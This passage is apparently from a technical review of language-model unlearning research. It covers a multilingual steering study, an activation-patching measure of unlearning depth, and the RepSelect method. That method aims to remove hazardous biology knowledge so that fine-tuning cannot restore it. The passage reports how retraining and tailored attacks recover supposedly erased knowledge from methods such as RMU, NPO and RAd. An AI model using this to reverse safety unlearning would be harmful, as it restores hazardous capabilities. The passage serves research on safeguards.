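Xiang and colleagues chose the steering strength that worked best on the forgotten questions, so their figures are upper limits. The models had learned the facts through fine-tuning, which may store them differently than pretraining does. Sondej and colleagues avoid benchmarks like TOFU for this reason, but they worry that such benchmarks make unlearning look more robust than it is.

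Some of the multilingual results show that a model can store a fact but fail to state it, even without unlearning. After learning the facts in English, Qwen answered only 11% of the German questions correctly. Telling it to answer the same questions in English raised its score by 61 points, so it had stored the facts but had trouble expressing them in German.

Unlearning seems to interfere at a similar stage. Xiang and colleagues found that it barely changed activations in the early and middle layers. Most of the change was in the later layers, which prepare the output. Unlearning in English also cut a model's Turkish score from 99% to about 44%, even though the model had learned the facts in Turkish and could answer only 11% of the questions in English. A general shift toward not answering would explain this drop better than the loss of facts stored in English, since the model could state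 so few of them in English before unlearning.

### Measuring depth with activation patching

For TOFU, researchers do have the ideal comparison, a model that never saw the forgotten authors. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use such a model to score unlearning from 0 (knowledge intact) to 1 (erased). Activation patching means copying activations from one model into another while it runs. Their procedure has four steps:

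1. Give a model that knows all the authors a question and its correct answer, and record the log-probability of the answer.
2. At one layer, replace the activations that predict the answer with those of the model that never saw the author. Let A be the resulting drop in log-probability.
3. Do the same with activations from the unlearned model, and let B be that drop.
4. Repeat this for every layer, and combine the results.

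The score for one question is:

depth = Σ A · min(1, max(0, B/A)) / Σ A

The sums cover only layers where A is above 0.05, because the comparison means little where lacking the knowledge makes no difference. The score is 1 if the unlearned model's activations are as unhelpful as the ignorant model's, and close to 0 if the knowledgeable model can still recover the answer from them.

In one example, DPO had trained a model to say "I don't know" instead of the answer "historical fiction". At layer 13, putting the ignorant model's activations into the knowledgeable model lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.299, while the unlearned model's activations lowered it by only 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.209, so most of the knowledge was still there. A similar score based on the logit lens was 0.801, which would suggest that most of it had gone. Unlearning had changed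 the activations enough to disrupt a fixed readout, but the knowledgeable model's remaining layers could still decode them.

To validate the measure, Lee and colleagues applied it to 30 models trained with the forgotten authors and 30 trained without them. It separated the two groups better than any of the 19 other measures they tried, and a threshold of 0.77 worked best. They then scored eight unlearning methods on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and only two exceeded 0.77. The version of RMU that did best on their other criteria scored 0.667, the best version of NPO scored 0.619, and ordinary training on "I don't know" answers scored 0.251.

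An average can hide large differences between questions. One model trained on "I don't know" answers scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on each of names, titles and descriptions. The researchers suggest that "I don't know" partly negates a "yes" but has no such connection to a book title.

RMU's score may overstate how much knowledge it removes. In its usual form, RMU leaves all the layers after the seventh unchanged, so they are the same as the knowledgeable model's later layers. A large random vector will disrupt these layers in both models, whether or not the original activation is still present. Patching shows that the later layers can't use the knowledge while the vector is there, but in Zephyr-7B they could use much of it once the vector was ablated. Ablating the added direction before patching would give a better estimate of how much RMU removes.

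The measure also needs a model that never learned the material, which is a problem for WMDP. Lee and colleagues found that averaging B alone, without that model, ranks methods in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.994. This average has no fixed scale, so it can show that one method unlearns more deeply than another but not that either has erased anything.

### Shared representations as the cause

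Sondej and colleagues argue that unlearning is easy to reverse because it changes the wrong part of the model's representation. They calculated the principal components of the activations on hazardous biology texts, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. The top components encoded broad content such as "virus" and "RNA", and even common words like "the". Activations on harmless biology texts also vary heavily along these components, with the top 50 accounting for 36% of the variation in Llama-3.1 8B. Details specific to the hazardous texts appeared in components with much less variation.

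The researchers then measured where training changes the weights. Of the change within the components they analysed, 34% fell in the top 50 for fine-tuning on hazardous text, compared with 33–41% for existing unlearning methods. Unlearning therefore alters much the same directions as later fine-tuning. Harmless text also depends on those directions, so unlearning damages general ability too.

Their method, RepSelect, steers the update away from them. It starts from an ordinary gradient for making the forget texts less likely, then splits the gradient into directions using singular value decomposition, which gives each direction a number λ for its strength. For the strongest directions, up to a chosen number, the method shrinks the update by:

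shrinkage factor = λ_min / λ

Here λ_min is the smallest λ in that group. With λ values of 10, 2 and 1, the factors are 0.1, 0.5 and 1, so the update shrinks by 90% along the strongest direction and stays the same along the weakest. After this scaling, only about 6% of the change is in the top 50 components.

The table shows the average probability that Llama-3.1 8B gave each token of the correct answer on WMDP biology. The hazardous texts used for retraining covered the same field but not the facts in the test.

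| | Original | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| After retraining on hazardous biology | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| After retraining on harmless biology | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| After retraining on Wikipedia | 16.3% | 13.7% | 2.0% |

With RepSelect, the model's MMLU score barely changed, from 64.0% to 63.8%. The model also showed forgetting in free writing, so the result isn't just an effect of how the researchers measured probability. After retraining, its written answers overlapped 16.9% with the correct ones, compared with 28.3% for the original model and 25.2% for the best of five other methods. Across three models and five datasets, the drop in answer probability that remained after retraining was 4 to 40 times larger with RepSelect than with the best of the other methods.

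That ratio is weaker evidence about robustness than it seems. Sondej and colleagues stopped every method once it had changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by a small fixed amount. At that point RMU had lowered the answer probability only from 16.0% to 15.9%, so there was almost no forgetting that could later be reversed. The comparison mostly shows that RepSelect makes the model forget far more than RMU does for the same disruption.

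A further test partly addresses this objection. When the researchers relaxed the limit by a factor of 30, the other methods stayed above 11% after retraining, while RepSelect fell to 0.5%. But they kept the settings they had chosen for the strict limit, which may not have suited the other methods. RepSelect's extra forgetting also came with a drop in MMLU score from an original 71.3% to 49.4%, a loss of nearly half the above-chance accuracy, though the researchers seem to have scored MMLU differently here.

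The method is less effective on behaviours than on knowledge. For responses that condone animal abuse, the reduction in per-token probability after retraining was only about 13%. Over 50 tokens, that would compound to make a particular answer about a thousandth as likely, but a model can express the same attitude in many different words.

The evidence that biology knowledge was removed is better for RepSelect than for RMU, RAd or RAb. Attacks tailored to RepSelect recovered less of it than ordinary fine-tuning did. However, Sondej and colleagues don't report the test that recovered the most from RAd, removing the average difference between the unlearned and original models' activations. RepSelect spreads its changes over many weak directions instead of adding one strong vector, so this test might well recover little.
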